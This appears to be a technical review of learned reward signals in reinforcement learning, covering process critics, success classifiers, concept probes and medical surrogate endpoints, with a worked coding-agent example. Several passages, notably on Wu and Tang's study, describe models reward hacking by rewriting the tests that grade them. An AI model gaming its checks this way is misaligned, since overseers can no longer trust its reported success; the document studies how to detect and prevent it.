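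Both methods also depend on another learned model, a classifier trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the old one's, because neither can calculate χ² exactly in a large environment. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained their classifier too little, and that the new policies still reached situations the starting policy never visited. The correlation provides no information about those situations, and the bounds do not apply there. Training the classifier more reduced these visits.

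Limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point restricts new skills as well as new exploits. An agent that goes from fixing 5% of bugs to fixing 50% has a χ² divergence of at least 4.3 from the starting policy, measured over whole attempts, however it improves. The method also doesn't help if every attempt by the starting policy fails, because the true reward then doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined.

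### Relearning the critic from final answers

Retraining the critic lets the policy move further, but new step labels are expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that needs labels only for final answers. PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how to get step scores from a model trained on whole responses.

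The critic is itself a language model, and a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference. A response's score is

score = β × log(critic's probability of the response ÷ reference's probability)

Training adjusts the critic until σ(score) predicts whether the final answer is correct. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits the score into one reward per token:

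token reward = β × log(critic's probability of the token ÷ reference's probability)

With the paper's β of 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.2 under the reference earns about +0.035 if the critic gives it 0.4, and about −0.035 if the critic gives it 0.1. The critic starts as a copy of the reference, so every token earns zero at first.

In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers or runs the tests. The results serve as a direct reward for the policy and as labels for updating the critic. If the policy finds a phrase that the critic overrates, training the critic on wrong answers that contain it lowers the score the critic gives that phrase.

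Cui and colleagues compared this with a critic they had trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses from other models. When they kept that critic fixed, it was good at telling correct responses from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy trained. Critics that they kept updating became more accurate, and the policies trained with them did better. The best critic started as a copy of the initial policy, with no earlier training as a critic.

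Accuracy may have fallen because the policy was exploiting the fixed critic, or only because its new responses were harder to judge. All these runs also rewarded correct answers, so they do not show the effect of using a fixed critic alone.

PRIME reached the same training reward as training on outcomes alone in 40% of the steps. Each step took about 28% longer, so the total time was roughly half. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. It was still 3.7 points ahead in a run of 800 steps, so its benefit went beyond faster early training.

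Another comparison suggests where the gain came from. Cui and colleagues tried the critic as a baseline and as a reward:

baseline: test result − score so far

reward: test result + final score − score so far

The reward version worked much better, and by these formulas it differs only in the critic's final score for the whole response, a term that potential-based shaping would subtract. PRIME therefore does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It relies on retraining the critic to protect against over-optimisation.

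This protects only against errors that the outcome exposes. If a policy reaches correct answers through unsound reasoning, the critic learns to reward that reasoning. PRIME also needs an outcome for every response, so the coding company would still have to run the hour-long test suite on each attempt. And PRIME drops problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so it does not help with problems where every attempt fails.

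*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the same log-ratio to agents' actions and describes PRIME as limited to pass-or-fail outcomes. That description is too narrow, since Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as their coding reward.

### Learning from successful and failed episodes

Robots pose a similar problem, because success is often rare and comes only at the end. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a classifier, or discriminator, to tell whether a situation and action came from a successful or a failed episode. If f is its estimated probability of success, the reward for a step is

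reward = success + λ × log(f ÷ (1 − f))

where success is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The program limits the logarithm to between −β and β, where β is now just a cap. With λ = 0.05, a step with an f of 0.8 earns about +0.07 and one with an f of 0.2 earns −0.07. Every finished episode joins the successes or the failures, and the classifier keeps learning from both.

Across 16 simulated kitchen tasks, this method raised the average success rate above 80%, usually much faster than training on success alone. A large pretrained robot policy reached 90% in about half as many steps. On a real robot arm, the method exceeded 80% on three tasks, including two that the robot failed to learn from success alone. A version that never added new successes to the classifier's data did worse in the kitchen tasks, which supports continuing to retrain the classifier.

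The method still needs some successes to learn from. After pretraining on demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 1% of episodes on one kitchen task. At that rate, the 20 episodes that Tsao and colleagues collected before reinforcement learning would have about an 82% chance of containing no successes. When they trained a robot from scratch, they supplied 200 successful demonstrations.

### Does this leave the best policy unchanged?

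Tsao and colleagues state that their reward does not change the optimal policy. Their theorem assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and that the program counts past visits separately for each time step. The proof compares situations from which success is still possible with dead ends:

1. No recorded success ever passed through a dead end at that time step, so every remaining step there earns the minimum, −λβ.
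2. On a path that ends in success, each step earns at least −λβ, and success adds 1.
3. From any situation where success is possible, succeeding therefore earns at least 1 more than entering a dead end.

The argument is sound, so every policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the old one. But some policies that were also best under the old reward may no longer be best. If two routes always succeed, the robot may come to prefer the one with more recorded successes, which is harmless when only success matters.

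The assumption about fixed results is more important. Suppose a robot can carry a cup in two ways, each with 100 recorded episodes of about 20 steps. Method A succeeds 60% of the time, but the result is unclear until the end. Method B succeeds 55% of the time, and whether the robot slips at the start decides the result. If it doesn't slip, every later step appears only in successful episodes and gets the maximum reward. If it slips, every later step gets the minimum.

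With λ = 0.05 and β = 2, B's steps earn an average total of about 0.2, and A's about 0.1. The total reward is about 0.75 for B and 0.7 for A, so the less successful method scores higher under the new reward. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover random environments.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using one classifier for all time steps. Suppose holding the gripper above a bowl has an f of 0.8, because successful episodes pass through that position. A robot that stayed there for 15 steps would earn slightly more than the 1 point for success. Retraining should stop this, since the episodes would fail and lower f. Giving the classifier the time step as well did not improve results on average in the tests, so in practice the robot's protection may come more from continual retraining than from the theorem.

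### Letting the outcome overrule the signal

A simpler precaution is to keep the real result in the reward and make it large enough to outweigh the learned score. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Its roughly 27,000 training episodes included collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects, many of them caused deliberately in simulation. Training without these failures raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131.

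In simulation, the robot acted in blocks of five steps, and the reward after each block was

reward = success + (5 ÷ maximum steps) × progress

The progress rewards can add up to at most 1 over an episode, so no failed episode can earn more than a successful one. But this limit does not guarantee that policies that succeed more often get higher average rewards. For example, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and earns an average of 0.3 for progress has an average reward of 0.8, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and earns an average of 0.6 for progress has an average reward of 1.0.

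Fang and colleagues describe the simulated results as competitive with or better than those from training on success alone. On a real robot, adding the progress score raised success from 6 to 8 out of 10 attempts at stacking cups, and from 4 to 7 out of 10 at putting a ball in a basket. If the score made no difference, a combined improvement at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

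The real robot's reward was less firmly tied to real outcomes. For each block until it finished, the robot lost 1 point minus the progress score. If the model mistakenly gave an unfinished task a score of 0.95, the robot would lose only 0.05 points per block by waiting, so it would have little incentive to finish.

Multiplying the learned score by the outcome, as in the Countdown probe experiment, ties the reward more strictly to real success. But when every attempt in a group fails, outcomes can't be used to rank them, so the policy either learns from the learned score alone or learns nothing from that group.

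The company can instead use the learned score early in training and then remove it. Forbes and colleagues describe Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which multiplies the extra reward by a weight that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, training uses only the real reward, so the final objective is correct even if the extra reward was badly wrong.

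The schedule must leave the policy enough time to recover. If the weight reaches zero before the agent can succeed, the cold start returns. If it falls too slowly, the policy may already have settled on behaviour that never succeeds, such as empty replies, and then it gets nothing to learn from in the real reward. In Forbes and colleagues' tests on Montezuma's Revenge, PIES was among the methods that did no better than the uncorrected bonus.

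With GRPO, the company would also have to normalise the reviewer's scores before applying the fading weight. If it applied the weight first, normalisation would cancel it in groups where every attempt fails, and fading would have no effect there.

### When there is no cheap outcome to check

All these remedies depend on a trustworthy result, but some tasks have none that a program can check easily. For example, an expert may need hours to grade a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek used experts' scores to train a language model, the verifier, to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's scores then served as a reward for the model that wrote proofs.

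A verifier trained only to match experts' scores could give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of criticisms, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. The verifier then received less reward when the meta-verifier rated its criticisms poorly. The criticisms' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier itself produced those ratings, so they are weak evidence that the criticisms improved that much.

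The experts' ratings add some outside information, and checking a specific criticism is usually easier than finding a fault in a long proof. But the meta-verifier is also a learned proxy, and it mainly corrects false alarms. If the verifier overlooks a fault and passes the proof, the meta-verifier has no criticism to check. A proof-writing policy would learn to exploit those mistaken passes.

DeepSeek partly addressed this by having the verifier check new proofs many times. A proof counted as correct only if no check found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones. Repetition works well against random oversights. If each check had an independent 50% chance of missing a fault, eight checks would all miss it only 0.4% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with kinds of fault that the verifier never recognises.

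The finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, so its learned reward evidently remained useful through training. To find errors that the verifier consistently misses, developers would need experts to grade a random sample of the proofs it passes, or a formal proof checker for proofs they can translate into the checker's language.

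## Testing whether a concept still means the same thing

Suppose the coding company also rewards its agent for explaining the cause of each bug. The company scores the explanations with a probe trained on comments that its engineers labelled. Halfway through training, the average score has doubled. The agent may be explaining more bugs, or the score may no longer measure whether it explains them.

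Concept stability can refer to three different things:

- Direction stability: the model still represents the concept along the same direction in its activations.
- Detector accuracy: the probe still classifies the policy's new outputs correctly.
- Human agreement: people would still apply the concept to the same cases.

A detector can fail even when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four language models. The training prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark in which safe and harmful prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" applied to a computer process or to a person. Tsatsos set a threshold at which each probe caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts. With the same models, probes and threshold, only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench,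 were caught.

With a lower threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were partly detecting alarming language instead of harm.

A probe can still match its labels when people no longer agree with them. Suppose the engineers label a comment as an explanation if it names a line of code and gives a reason. The agent could learn a stock sentence that satisfies this rule for any bug. The probe's output would still match the rule, but the engineers would no longer call the comment an explanation.

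### Comparing directions and probes

The usual test of direction stability has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.
2. Run them through the starting model, and subtract the average activations of the texts without the concept from the average of those with it. The result is a direction, a.
3. Do the same with the same texts in the trained model to get a direction, b.
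4. Calculate the cosine similarity, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°, and 0.82 to about 35°. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

Scaling the activations can change the result, because a few are much larger than the rest and can dominate the calculation. In one of Tsatsos's models, cosines computed from unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on the prompts used. Tsatsos therefore divided each activation by its usual spread.

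Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how far apart the two groups of texts are. If that distance shrinks, the probe's scores bunch together and a fixed threshold may stop working, even if the direction stays the same. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured this distance for seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking. Training models to imitate worked solutions reduced the distance for several concepts, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly preserved it. Changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour at strengths from 0.57 to 0.95, so internal measurements can be informative about behaviour.

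A more direct test is to apply the old probe to the new checkpoint. Researchers keep the probe's weights and scaling fixed, run labelled texts through the new model, and measure the probe's AUROC. Tsatsos did this with two successors of each model, one trained to imitate a reasoning model and one trained to follow instructions. The directions had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

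The probe kept working because its score depends only on movement along its own direction. If the two groups of texts formed equal, round clouds, a rotation of θ would multiply their separation by cos θ. At 30°, 87% of the separation would remain, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90, and the actual loss was usually smaller. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) likewise found that closer alignment between two models' activations does not mean that probes transfer better between them. In the hallucination project, the original and trained models' activations worked about equally well for choosing comments.

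When an old probe fails, the cause may be the probe itself rather than a change in the concept. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested two probe designs that predict whether a model will answer correctly. One kept an AUROC of about 0.75 on a much later checkpoint, while the other's fell from 0.67 to 0.56, close to chance.

Training a new probe on the new model's activations can help show why the old one fails. If the new probe works, the information is still there but the model represents it differently. If the new probe also fails, the model may no longer separate the cases at that layer, or the labels may no longer fit the cases.

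*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small base model with the same model after GRPO training. The direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 between the two models, an angle of about 63°. A newly trained probe still had an AUROC of 1.00. However, a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.99, so the probe may have needed little beyond vocabulary.

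Other results suggest that reinforcement learning usually moves activations less than this. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, activations for the same prompt before and after reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Supervised training can cause more movement, and *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted most early in instruction training. Nabi used a public GRPO model, so some of the movement may come from other differences between the two models. None of these studies rewarded a policy for the concept score itself, which is the case that matters for a concept reward.

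### Stable directions in a model that cheats

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, April 2026), a study of reward hacking, reported unusually stable directions. Wu and Tang trained two small language models on LeetCode programming problems, with and without access to overwrite the function that tested their code. With this access, Phi-4-mini learned to rewrite the tests in 99.9% of attempts. When Wu and Tang then removed the access, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without access.

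The researchers found directions for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of an evaluation. Each direction came from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair, the first sentence was a plan to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric was the number of tickets closed, and the second was a plan to fix the problem. For all three concepts, the direction in the starting model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the direction in the trained models, both those with access to the tests and those without.

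Wu and Tang conclude that the original directions remain valid for studying the trained models. The cosines support this for the sentence pairs, but they don't show that any of the concepts would be a safe reward. Every model was given the same sentences, so the cosines don't measure how the probe scores the trained policy's code. The rewards in these runs also came from the tests, so the policy had no incentive to find outputs with inaccurate concept scores. Because Wu and Tang's formula uses unscaled activations, a few large ones may have contributed to the high cosines.

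The shortcut direction's scores on the policy's own attempts are better evidence that it works. They separated hacking from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The detector therefore worked on new outputs, at least while training did not use its score.

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score as a penalty during training. The best version reduced hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B. A lot of hacking remained, even though the direction had looked almost perfectly stable.

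The remaining hacking doesn't prove that the policy found errors in the detector, because the penalty compares each attempt only with others in its group. If z is an attempt's distance above the group's average shortcut score, in standard deviations, its reward becomes

reward × (1 − 2σ(z))

Since σ(z) is above 0.5 whenever z is positive, this turns a positive reward negative. Attempts below the average keep their full reward. If all 16 attempts in a group rewrite the tests, roughly half of them may still earn full marks, however well the direction detects shortcuts. Researchers would need to label the penalised policy's attempts and compare the labels with the shortcut scores to find out how much hacking the detector missed.

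### How an old test set can mislead

Suppose the coding company's engineers label 1,000 comments written before training. The probe counts a comment as an explanation if its score is above 0.5. It misses 20 correct explanations, accepts 20 comments that explain nothing, and accepts all 10 comments that confidently give a wrong cause. That is 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is 95%.

Training then makes confident wrong explanations much more common. In this invented example, the probe treats each kind of comment exactly as it did before. It gives a score above 0.9 to 40% of correct explanations, 90% of confident wrong ones and none of the rest:

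| Kind of comment | Before training | Of these, above 0.9 | After training | Of these, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 500 | 200 | 450 | 180 |
| Confident wrong explanation | 10 | 9 | 300 | 270 |
| No explanation | 490 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

Before training, 200 of the 209 top-scoring comments were correct, a precision of 96%. After training, the number of top-scoring comments more than doubled to 450, but the number of correct ones fell to 180, a precision of 40%.

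The probe's accuracy on the old test set is still 95%. If the probe reads a frozen model, this figure cannot change, because the texts, activations and weights are the same. Adding more old comments would not help either, since only about 1% of them are the kind that now causes most of the mistakes. A random sample of new comments would reveal the problem, because the probe's accuracy on them is about 67%.

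Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why even unlimited data from the old policy may not be enough. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best on the old policy's outputs. A different approximation may work better on the new policy's outputs.

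Their remedy reuses the old labels but gives more weight to outputs that the current policy is more likely to write. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the trained policy's summaries above reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% under standard training. But a run that changed only the reference policy for the KL penalty reached 67.5%, so reweighting may account for only about a third of the gain. Reweighting also cannot supply information about a trick that is absent from the old data.

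A verifier, which judges whether an answer is correct, can improve on a fixed test but produce a worse policy when used as a reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier to recheck mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised on a fixed test from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when they used the fine-tuned verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it. The best version of that policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original verifier.

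The choice of prompts also affects how well a test of the reward model predicts the results of training. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the training prompts was a much better predictor than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Benchmark accuracy was even negatively correlated with the gain in true reward.

### Labelling what the policy writes now

The most direct test of a concept reward is to label new outputs, including those with the highest scores. The company could do this at regular intervals:

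1. Sample comments from the current agent on bugs it has not trained on.
2. Select the top 5% by probe score, plus a random sample of the rest.
3. Mix them with comments from before training, and hide the scores and dates from the engineers who label them.
4. Compare the precision among top-scoring comments with its value at earlier checkpoints.

With 100 labelled comments from the top group, a measured precision of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish it from 96%.

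Top-scoring outputs need a separate sample because serious errors among them can barely change average accuracy. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a reward model picks the best of 64 outputs, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Even if every output in that 1% were wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. The theory in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly attributes over-optimisation during training mainly to errors among high-reward outputs.

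Wrong answers can dominate the top scores even if they score lower on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this happens with normally distributed scores when wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[ (difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ]

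samples. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the spread of wrong answers is 0.3 points larger, this happens at about 260 samples.

Such failures were rare in the data that Gui and colleagues examined. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, and the top-scoring eighth of outputs was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations about as well as their measure of the top scores did, so average measures still have some use. But the outputs came from policies that had not trained on these reward models, and training could make such failures more common.

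One check at the start of training is not enough, even if it uses the policy's own outputs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared two deliberately faulty checkers for numerical answers, one that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse training, apparently because it pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

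A verifier may also look worse when it checks a stronger policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The comparison was between different models, not stages of one policy's training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with tests that passed some incorrect programs, and the amount of incorrect code that earned a reward stayed flat during training.

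In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked a reward model that estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct, using 25,600 of the policy's own answers during training. On average, its estimates differed from the actual success rates by 0.074, about half the error of a standard language-model judge built on the same underlying model. They found no sign of reward hacking. But on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the average estimate was 28%, while only 17% of answers were correct.

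Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the reward model. The runs lasted only 100 steps. Their error measure averages over all scores, so it could miss a fault confined to the highest ones.

Fresh labels are reliable only if the people who provide them judge well. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which training on human preferences created a "performance illusion" because the policy had learned to exploit biases in how people judged its answers. The company's engineers should therefore check each stated cause against the code instead of judging how convincing it sounds. They can also reword some high-scoring comments to see whether the score depends on style, as Tiwari and colleagues did with a process critic.

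Mixing in old comments also lets the company test whether engineers still agree with their earlier judgments. If engineers now reject comments that they accepted before training, their standard has changed, and the company has to decide which standard to use before it retrains the probe.

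## Testing the signal against delayed return

Even if fresh labels show that the coding company's probe still recognises correct explanations, the company does not know whether an agent that explains more bugs also fixes more of them. Medicine and economics have dealt with this problem for longer, because results such as survival or lifetime earnings can take years to arrive. Researchers often measure an early marker instead, such as the size of a tumour. Medical researchers call this kind of substitute a surrogate endpoint.

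### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Among people who have survived a heart attack, those with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry record, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The trial had three steps:

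1. Doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats.
2. Only the 1,727 patients whose premature beats a drug had suppressed went on to the next step.
3. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%) over an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats and cardiac arrests, but 33 of these events occurred among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

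The drugs had suppressed premature beats in every patient who entered the random comparison, so a faulty measurement does not explain this result. The beats predicted which untreated patients were at risk, but suppressing them with these drugs did not make patients safer. A finding about a marker applies to the treatments and patients that researchers tested, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended this one to patients with quite different heart conditions.

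### Prentice's criterion

Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for whether the treatment affects the marker should also be a valid test for whether it affects the real result. The main condition is that once the marker is known, the treatment provides no further information about the result:

P(result | marker, treatment) = P(result | marker)

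CAST's marker did not meet this condition. If the risk of death had depended only on premature beats, the patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo. They died more often, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists four conditions that researchers often use to check the criterion. The treatment must improve both the result and the marker, and the two must be correlated. After adjusting for the marker, the treatment's effect on the result must no longer be statistically significant. A small study can meet this last condition just because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect.

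By contrast, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the exact criterion a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Estimating the size of the remaining effect is therefore more useful than asking whether it is exactly zero.

The criterion can fail even if the treatment affects the result only through the marker. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen when hidden causes affect both the marker and the result. For example, people with more free time may use an online service more this week and be more likely to use it next year. A change that increases this week's use will not give anyone more free time, so its long-term effect may be smaller than the correlation suggests.

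### The surrogate index

One marker rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

1. In an older dataset that includes the long-term result, fit a model that predicts the result from the early markers and people's background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the result for each person in a new experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
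3. Compare the average prediction for treated and untreated people.

The comparison gives the treatment's long-term effect under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, treatment is random, or as good as random among people with the same background.
- Surrogacy: the markers together satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same markers and background have the same distribution of results in both datasets.

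Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with online advertisements. In old data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overestimate its sales. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index would reduce the error.

They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that had followed participants for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues then set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict this effect. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places, using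 early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table compares its estimates with the programme's average effect on employment up to that point:

| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the average over the first 18 months was nearly twice the long-term effect. The index came close to the long-term effect because people's early records in the other places helped predict how long they would stay employed.

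Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions on the data they had set aside. After accounting for 18 months of markers, the treatment was associated with only 0.4 points of further employment, which was indistinguishable from zero and supports surrogacy. Comparability failed, because long-term employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere, a statistically clear difference. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when they are compared.

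Without these assumptions, the data support much weaker conclusions. If surrogacy might not hold, the 18-month data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. A developer who uses an index therefore needs some long-term results to check it against.

Optimising an early marker is a harder test of the marker than using it to estimate an effect. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

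### Applying the criterion to training

Prentice's criterion was not designed for reinforcement learning, but it can be adapted by treating further training as the treatment, the learned score as the marker and success as the result:

P(success | score, checkpoint) = P(success | score)

The test is whether outputs with equal scores have different success rates at different checkpoints. Suppose the coding company takes 1,000 attempts from an early checkpoint and 1,000 from a late one, all on the same bugs, and runs the full tests on each. The numbers are invented:

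| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reviewer score | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Attempts with scores above 0.8 | 100 | 800 |
| Of these, passed | 80 (80%) | 360 (45%) |
| Other attempts | 900 | 200 |
| Of these, passed | 180 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Overall success | 26% | 40% |

If scores had kept their early relationship to success, 68% of the late attempts would have passed, but only 40% did. The reviewer now greatly overrates the agent, though the agent has still improved. Overall success would fall below its starting level only if fewer than 27.5% of the high-scoring attempts passed. The company therefore needs to measure success at equal scores to check whether it can still trust the reviewer, and overall success to check whether the agent is getting better.

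Wahi describes a real system with a larger gap. A change to its prompt raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Two details can distort the comparison. Scores above 0.8 include both 0.81 and 0.99, so the company should use narrower ranges if it has enough data. Also, if only easy bugs got high scores early on and hard ones get them later, success at equal scores may fall even though the agent has learned no trick. To account for this, the company should compare success among bugs of similar difficulty.

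Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a related test for language models that judge other models' answers. They use a small set of expensive labels to learn how the judge's scores relate to true quality. For each new policy, they collect a few more labels and check whether

average of (true quality − predicted quality) = 0

In the coding example, this average is 0.40 − 0.68 = −0.28. They tried the check on 4,961 prompts and five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The relationship learned from the base policy held for the three ordinary alternatives but overestimated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31.

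This check is weaker than Prentice's criterion, because overrated outputs in one range of scores can offset underrated ones in another. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the scores separately when that matters. They used GPT-5 to measure "true" quality, so their experiment shows that the check can detect disagreement with a stronger model but doesn't test whether it can detect disagreement with people.

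### How many episodes the test needs

A fall from 80% to 45% is easy to detect, but a company would want to notice a problem much earlier. Suppose 60% of high-scoring attempts pass at one checkpoint, and the company wants to detect a fall to 55%. It uses a 5% significance level and wants 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of that size if it has happened. The number of attempts needed from each checkpoint is

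n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. With 0.60 and 0.55, this gives

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

At an hour per test, that is about 1,530 hours of computing for each checkpoint. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes only about 385 attempts, and detecting a fall from 80% to 45% takes fewer than 30.

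These figures count only high-scoring attempts. If a tenth of the early agent's attempts score above 0.8, it has to make about 15,300 attempts to produce 1,530 high-scoring ones. The reviewer can score them all within a few hours, so the company needs to run the full tests only on those that score high.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same bug tend to succeed or fail together. With m attempts per bug and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

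1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight attempts per bug and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, which raises the number of attempts needed from 1,530 to about 6,900. Trying many bugs once each is therefore more informative than trying a few bugs repeatedly. Using the same bugs at both checkpoints also helps, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel.

A company that finds no significant fall has not shown that the score is sound. It should decide in advance how large a fall it can tolerate, then check whether the margin of error rules out anything larger.

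### When to test and when to stop

If the training reward already includes test results, the company can compare the success rates of attempts with equal scores throughout training with little extra work. It still needs some bugs that were not used in training, because the agent may have learned the answers to the ones that were.

If real tests take too much computing to run on every attempt, the company needs to choose when to run them. The Countdown probe's score and the policy's accuracy diverged after about 30 steps, and one policy trained on a process critic collapsed suddenly at about step 270. A test every 500 steps would have come too late in both cases. The company could instead test whenever the mean score has risen by 0.05, with a maximum interval between tests in case the score stops moving. A rise from 0.50 to 0.85 would then require eight tests, including one at the start. At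 1,530 attempts per test, these would take about 12,240 hours of computing, or about 3,080 hours if the company only needs to detect 10-point falls.

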